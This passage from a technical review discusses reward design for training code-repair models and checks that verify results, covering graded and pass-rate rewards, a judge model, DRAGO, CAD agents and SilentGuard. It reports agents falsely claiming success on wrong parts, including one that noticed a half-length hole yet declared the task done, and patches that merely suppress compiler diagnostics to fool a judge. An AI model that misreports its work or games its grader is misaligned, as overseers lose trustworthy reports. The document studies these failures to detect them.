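| Layered reward, then layered with step scores | 212 (53.0%) | 359 (89.75%) |

The paper presents the second and third rows as evidence that the strict reward does worse, but their accuracy differs by only two patches. The layered run produced 14 more patches that compiled, 12 of which were wrong. Another comparison in the paper lists the layered run's compile rate as 86.25% instead of 87.75%, with the same accuracy, so small differences between these runs mean little.

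The agent's behavior differed more. After the switch to the strict reward, 71.7% of its edit commands succeeded, compared with 79.1% under the layered reward, and it reached the step limit more often. This suggests that half credit made training more stable, though there was only one run of each kind.

The experiment doesn't test the main argument for half credit, which is that it helps early in training, when correct repairs are rare. The model that switched to the strict reward had already trained for 239 steps with the layered one. A fairer test would use the strict reward from the start.

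### Scoring the steps

The step scores produced a clearer gain. GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, so in a successful repair it reinforces a pointless file search as much as the edit that fixed the bug. To correct this, Kimi K2.5 scored each step from 0 to 1 for how much it helped. If two steps of equal length score 0.9 and 0.3, dividing each score by their average of 0.6 gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5 in the update. In an attempt with a negative advantage, the weights are reversed, so the worse step gets the larger penalty.

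The scores apply only to attempts that compile, and they don't change an attempt's advantage. If an attempt that uses a shortcut has a positive advantage, the scores can shift the reinforcement from one step to another but can't remove it.

With step scores, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 53.0%, and the average number of steps fell from 23.50 to 17.02. The model with step scores solved 36 problems that the model without them missed, and missed 16 that the other solved (p ≈ 0.006). The choice of evaluation problems is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though chance differences between the two training runs could. The paper's main result, a rise from 38.5% to 53.5%, includes the effects of the layered reward, the step scores and the handling of technical faults. Li, Su and colleagues did not test the fault handling separately, because early runs that left out any one part of it often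 became unstable.

### The judge behind the reward

Without tests, accuracy depends on the judge, Kimi K2.5. Li, Su and colleagues had people check 400 compiling patches, half of which the judge had accepted. Its verdicts matched theirs on 360 patches. It wrongly accepted 24 and wrongly rejected 16. Of the 24 it wrongly accepted, 11 only suppressed the compiler's diagnostic message, a shortcut the judge was meant to catch.

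Because the same judge scored patches in training and in the final evaluation, the model could have learned to write incorrect patches that the judge scores highly. The check found no sign of this. Agreement was between 89% and 91% for each of the four trained models.

After correcting for the judge's errors, Li, Su and colleagues estimate that step scores added 6.2 points instead of 5.0. But their correction assumes that the judge could wrongly accept patches that fail to compile, and those patches never reach it. A simpler correction uses the rates from the human check, where 88% of accepted patches and 8% of rejected patches that compiled were right. Accuracy is then about 45.3% without step scores and 49.6% with them, a gain of 4.3 points rather than the uncorrected 5.0.

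### Graded rewards for failed programs

Partial credit for code is older than GRPO. In 2022, *CodeRL* used the shop example's reward scale, from −1 for a compile error to +1 for passing all tests. From each program's reward, it subtracted the reward of a baseline program, which the model wrote by always choosing the most likely next token. If the baseline crashed, a program that ran but failed a test scored −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training reinforced it despite its wrong output.

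The variant without this baseline did worst of those *CodeRL* tested. It penalised every wrong program, even those better than what the model would normally write. The result supports using a baseline, but it doesn't show whether four reward levels work better than two.

Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, used a graded reward to train Qwen3-32B to write fast programs. A failed program earns:

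- −0.05 if the response contains no usable code
- 0 if the code does not compile
- 0.05 if it crashes
- 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong result

A correct program earns at least 0.15, and more if it is fast. When no attempt is correct, GRPO enlarges the small reward differences between failures.

The table shows results on 306 test tasks. The baseline here is a simple program supplied with each task.

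| Reward in training | Correct | Correct and faster than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% |
| Without grades for failures | 39.5% | 31.1% |
| Without the bonus for beating the baseline | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| Without the bonus for matching an expert's program | 39.9% | 31.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% |

Removing the grades for failures lowered the share of correct programs by 15 points, but removing either speed bonus lowered it by almost as much. The correctness-only reward, which doesn't grade failures either, reached 50.0%, so the model probably didn't need the grades to learn to write correct programs.

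The full reward leads correctness alone by 14 tasks, which could be due to chance. Its lead on speed is larger, at 45 tasks. Jing and colleagues trained each version once, with the same random seed, and say the results can't establish whether any one component is necessary.

### Rewards for the share of tests passed

Tests allow finer partial credit. A program that passes 15 of 20 tests might earn 0.75, whereas a reward that requires passing every test would give it 0. The pass-rate reward lets GRPO learn from many groups in which no program passes all the tests.

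*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, describes a trial of the pass-rate reward on a model with 24 billion parameters. Mistral normally discards groups in which all attempts earn the same reward, since they carry no information. With the pass-rate reward, it discarded a third as much data, and training was faster. But after 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained with the strict reward, so Mistral did not adopt the change.

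Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models for 768 steps and evaluated them on 403 programming problems. For one model they also tried RLOO, a method that compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives the share of problems solved by a single attempt and by at least one of 16.

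| Model and method | Strict, 1 attempt | Pass rate, 1 attempt | Strict, 16 attempts | Pass rate, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With GRPO, the pass-rate reward put the DeepSeek model ahead early in training, but the lead disappeared. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the signal from partly correct programs while fully correct ones are still rare.

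The pass-rate reward did not clearly improve final performance. With one attempt, results were nearly equal except for Qwen3-4B, which did worse with the pass-rate reward. With 16 attempts, models trained with this reward scored about 2 points lower in all four comparisons. Each gap is small, but their consistency suggests that the reward may slightly narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

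One reason is that a program that passes more tests isn't always closer to being correct. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests, but the numbers became so large that it ran out of time on the rest. Another program used a better method but had a logic error and passed fewer tests. The first program got the higher pass-rate reward, although the second needed only a small correction.

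To see how common this is, Li, Liu and colleagues examined groups of attempts at 392 problems where no attempt had passed every test. Another language model sorted the programs into those close to a correct solution and those with an unhelpful approach. In 225 groups (57.4%), a program with an unhelpful approach had a positive advantage while one close to correct had a negative advantage. The sorting may contain mistakes, but in a second test that didn't depend on it, a single training update on these groups barely changed the probability that the model being trained would write a known correct solution.

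### When no attempt succeeds

Partial credit can improve a model's final performance if the model would otherwise have no successes to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which programs sort robots by the pattern of colours on a tape. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in training. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote no fully correct programs in 128 attempts per puzzle.

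| Reward in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict | No progress |
| Pass rate | Early progress on individual tests, but fewer than 0.01% of programs passed all tests |
| Pass rate first, then strict | Nearly 100% of puzzles solved |

After the switch to the strict reward, fewer than 1% of programs passed all their tests for about 450 steps, and then the rate rose suddenly to almost 100%. The earlier pass-rate reward only had to make complete solutions slightly more likely, because the strict reward could then reinforce them. Each training step included 768 programs, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a complete solution about every 13 steps. When one program in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 under the strict reward, which strongly reinforces it.

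Li, Liu and colleagues also tried switching from the pass-rate reward to the strict one after 256 of their 768 steps. The DeepSeek model then solved 40.6% of problems with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, almost the same as with the strict reward throughout. The outcome probably differed because this model already solved many problems at the start, which gave the strict reward plenty of successes to reinforce. The puzzles also belonged to one family and shared a strategy, so a model that discovered it could solve all of them, whereas ordinary programming problems have less in common.

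The model that repaired failed builds started with an accuracy of 38.5%. If every problem were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The actual figure is higher because some problems are much harder than others, but the model would probably have had enough successes to learn from under the strict reward, without half credit for compiling.

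## Checks that look at the result instead of the run

A compiler can't distinguish a real fix from a deleted function call, because the code compiles either way. A check has to examine the result to find this kind of error. In the shop example, the program ran and printed an average price of 6. Ten units sold at that average would bring in 60, but the shop took only 28, so the average must be wrong.

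Software that detects such an error can withhold the number, which removes a silent error but leaves the shop without an answer. It can also try to repair the program, but task accuracy rises only if the repair works. Three systems from 2026 that check results differ widely in how often they repair the errors they detect.

### Specifications that run but are wrong

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studies formal specifications that language models write for solvers. In logic, the solver determines whether a conclusion follows from given statements. In constraint problems, it looks for a solution, such as a work schedule, that meets a list of requirements. In planning, it looks for steps that lead from a starting situation to a goal. The table shows results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

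| | Logic | Constraints | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specifications | 1,088 of 5,020 | 220 of 346 | 187 of 600 |
| Wrong specifications that ran | 957 (88.0%) | 86 (39.1%) | 187 (100%) |
| Accuracy, one attempt | 78.6% | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy, ideal choice from three attempts | 81.3% | 46.0% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy after diagnosis and repair | 88.8% | 59.9% | 70.2% |

Silent error rates, which the second row does not show, were about 20% in logic, 41% in constraint problems and 31% in planning. The planning rate is inflated because 116 of the 187 failures came from faulty problem descriptions, such as ones that gave a robot's own name as its position. Without those problems, the rate is about 15%.

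Solver errors help only when a specification fails to run. Across four models, a repair loop that responded only to these errors raised accuracy by 10.7 points on constraint problems but made almost no difference on logic and planning problems. Fresh attempts didn't help much either. On the harder of two sets of logic problems, Sonnet's three attempts gave different answers on only 7 of 500 problems, so it usually repeated its mistakes.

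The repair system, called DRAGO, looks for errors without a reference answer. Its diagnosis uses fixed rules and a solver, not a language model:

| Check | Example of a finding | Source of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Contract check | A relation has the wrong number of arguments | The required format and vocabulary |
| Solver probe | The problem becomes solvable without one group of requirements | Extra solver runs |
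| Alignment check | The specification has four objects, but the description mentions five | Numbers and phrases in the description |

In one scheduling problem, the specification required bus drivers to cover pieces of work numbered 1 to 24. The data used numbers up to 23, with 0 as a placeholder, so no shift covered number 24. The solver reported only that there was no solution. A language model that reviewed the specification incorrectly identified the 0 as the cause, and its repair failed. DRAGO removed groups of requirements one at a time and found that the coverage rule caused the conflict. It passed this finding and the range of the data to the model, which then limited the rule to pieces of work that existed.

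DRAGO keeps a rewrite only if it runs and the same checks find fewer faults in it. Other rules block some rewrites that make the problem easier, for example by dropping part of a goal. In logic, a change from "uncertain" to a definite answer usually also needs support from a second specification that the model writes from scratch, so this step isn't fully deterministic.

Across four models and five benchmarks, DRAGO raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 points over a single attempt and 8.7 points over a loop in which the model reviewed its own specification. It broke 1.3% of the specifications that were right at first, while self-review broke 11.8%. On constraint problems, it averaged 2.65 model calls, compared with 3.57 for self-review. The main extra work for researchers is writing new diagnostic rules for each formal language.

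DRAGO is better at repair than these diagnoses alone would suggest. On logic problems, it flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications but also 42.6% of the right ones. Since most specifications were right, a flagged one was more likely to be right than wrong. DRAGO probably flags so many right ones partly because it treats an undecided conclusion as a possible fault, although "uncertain" is the correct answer to about a third of the problems. The acceptance rules rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have made a right answer wrong.

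DRAGO often misses requirements that the model left out. In one logic problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types, so he must be the sixth. The model wrote that each type is a wild turkey but omitted that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types. Without that rule, the solver could not prove the conclusion, and the system returned "uncertain". Perturbation, the method from the optimisation experiments, targets missing constraints, but DRAGO has no equivalent test.

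Planning improved little for a similar reason. A specification can describe a solvable problem other than the one in the text. The faulty descriptions limited accuracy to 80.7%, but Haiku rose only from 58.0% to 60.7%, so they only partly explain why the gain was small.

### Mechanical parts with the wrong dimensions

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested agents that write code for computer-aided design (CAD). The 13 tasks were to design mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Software measured each finished part and compared it with requirements the researchers had written in advance, such as dimensions and hole positions. In this study, a silent error is a valid solid that fails at least one requirement even though the agent claims to have finished.

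Four models attempted each task three times in three set-ups. In the first, the agent had a single attempt and no measurements. In the second, the measurement loop, the software ran the code and returned the part's measurements, but not the required values or a verdict. The software accepted a claim of success only after the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. In the third, the checker pipeline, the same model acted separately as planner, coder and checker, and the checker compared the measurements with the task description.

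The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Outcome, of 156 attempts | Single attempt | Measurement loop | Checker pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, success claimed | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Right, no claim | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Valid but wrong part, success claimed (silent error) | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| No valid part, success claimed | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed, no claim | 1 | 30 | 56 |

With a single attempt, agents claimed success 98% of the time but succeeded in only 64.1% of attempts. The checker pipeline cut silent errors from 22 to 4 and false claims of success from 55 to 4. It claimed success in only 57.1% of attempts, and true success fell slightly to 61.5%, as failures rose from 56 to 60. The checker turned false claims into admitted failures but didn't produce more correct parts.

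Only three of these 56 admitted failures were valid parts with wrong features that the checker had caught. In the other 53, the coder never produced a valid part. Rodrigues and colleagues attribute the extra crashes to the coder receiving the checker's comments instead of the raw output. The checker also withheld 11 parts that were right. When the researchers matched attempts by task, model and repetition, 19 of the 22 original silent errors had disappeared. Since the pipeline held back only three valid but wrong parts, at least 16 of the 19 must have become right parts or attempts with no valid part.

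The measurement loop reduced silent errors and improved the parts, with 121 right instead of 100. The rule about claims seems to have mattered. In another version, the agent received similar measurements but could change its code and claim success before seeing the new measurements. It made 14 silent errors, and its success rate was 64.1%, the same as with a single attempt. The difference in silent errors could be chance (p = 0.056), and the researchers ran this version for two of the models three months later. The evidence that the rule made claims more reliable is stronger, since 96.0% of claims were right with the rule and 67.6% without it.

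The loop still relied on the model to act on the measurements. One part needed a hole through its full 30 mm length, but the hole stopped at 15 mm. The agent noted in its final reply that the hole was half the required length but still claimed to have finished.

The measurement loop also used about 4.6 times as many tokens as a single attempt, and the checker pipeline used about 5.4 times as many.

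### What the grader missed

The original grading checks were too lenient. For example, one plate passed with holes 5 mm deep that should have gone through its full 8 mm. The researchers added checks for hole depth and other properties, then regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. Of the 48 silent errors in the regraded set, the original checks had counted 17 as successes.

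Extra requirements can only make a part harder to pass, so the lack of changes in the other direction doesn't show that the grader never rejects a correct part. A blind review by an expert, who was a co-author, is better evidence. The expert examined 81 parts and disagreed with the grader on 14, of which 10 came from one task. That task asked for an L-shaped bracket with a base of 60 by 40 mm and an 8 mm wall. The grader included the wall in the 40 mm, while the expert added it outside, for a total of 48 mm.

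Without the bracket, the numbers of silent errors were 16, 2 and 0 of 144 attempts, so the main comparison still holds, although exact measurements can't show what an ambiguous instruction means.

### Counts that have to add up

A data service can also return a wrong result with a status code that means success. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a commercial people-search service that ignored two malformed company-size ranges and returned the same count for both. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tried plausible but wrong filter names on 15 public research services. Ten ignored at least one of these filters without returning an error. The chemistry database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225.

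Their system, SilentGuard, can detect many of these errors without knowing the right count. If *N* is the number of matching records, *C* is one condition and *F* is the rest of the query, then:

*N*(*F* and *C*) + *N*(*F* and not *C*) = *N*(*F*)

Suppose a catalogue has ten tumour samples, six of which passed quality control, and a user asks how many passed. The table shows the counts if the quality-control filter works, if the service ignores it, and if the agent mistakenly asks for reviewed samples instead.

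| Query | Filter works | Filter ignored | Wrong filter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and condition | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Tumour and not condition | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Sum of the two | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Tumour | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the service ignores the filter, the counts add up to 20 instead of 10, which breaks the identity. A wrong filter gives the user 7 instead of 6, but the counts still add up to 10. The identity tests whether the service applied the query it received, so it can't detect a query that doesn't match the user's question.

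Dip and colleagues examined the final queries behind 60 wrong answers from real services and found that the identity would have caught only eight. Of the other 52, the agent had dropped a condition in 14 and had written a different query that the service answered consistently in 38. The identity raised no false alarms on 49 right answers.

SilentGuard did much better on the faults it was designed for. The researchers planted six kinds of fault in a test service and ran 36 counting tasks with each. The identity flagged 97.2% of the 216 results and none of the results from tasks without a fault. The published rates imply that 174 of the 216 counts were wrong and that the check caught all of them. It also flagged 36 correct counts because one of the faults made the service mishandle "not", so the service answered the original query correctly but failed on the extra one.

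On three real services, SilentGuard's checks flagged all 15 queries with a typo in a filter's value and none of the 15 correctly spelled ones. For some queries, SilentGuard changed the value and checked whether the count changed, instead of using the identity. Missing data can still cause false alarms. If one of the ten tumour samples has no quality result and the service leaves it out of both filtered counts, they add up to 6 + 3 = 9 instead of 10, even though the 6 is correct.

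Each condition requires two extra queries. On runs with a fault, SilentGuard took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used almost three times as many tokens, although it needed no second model to judge the results.

### From detection to repair

Detecting a wrong count helps only if the agent or its software acts on it. The table gives average results for seven open models under the planted faults.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong count | Right count | No count |
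|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Withhold the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |
| Recalculate the count another way | 3.0% | 57.3% | 39.7% |

A warning alone hardly helped, as with the agent that noticed its hole was too short. But with a warning, the share of wrong counts from GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, though its accuracy on tasks without a fault also fell, from 98.6% to 77.8%.

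SilentGuard almost eliminated wrong counts by giving no answer. This didn't reduce accuracy on fault-free tasks, where the open models stayed at 84.9%. But when the service was faulty, the share of right counts fell from 16.4% to 2.4%.

Agents could recover when the check supplied missing information. In a test with nine real services, the documentation gave one filter the wrong name. SilentGuard compared the name with the service's published list of parameters and rejected the query. The share of correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, and using this comparison alone gave a similar result, 70.8%. For several services, the rejection included the allowed names, so the agent could find the right filter, much as it could with the Eurostat metadata card.

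Recalculating the count was far more successful than withholding it under the planted faults, but the researchers had designed recalculation for those faults. They later wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the software on 216 tasks without a language model.

| Method | Wrong | Right | No count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| Withhold | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Recalculate | 102 | 79 | 35 |

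SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts, all of which had passed its check, and withheld 43 right ones. Recalculation corrected all nine wrong counts under one kind of fault, but under another the number of right counts fell from 16 to 2. In total, it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.
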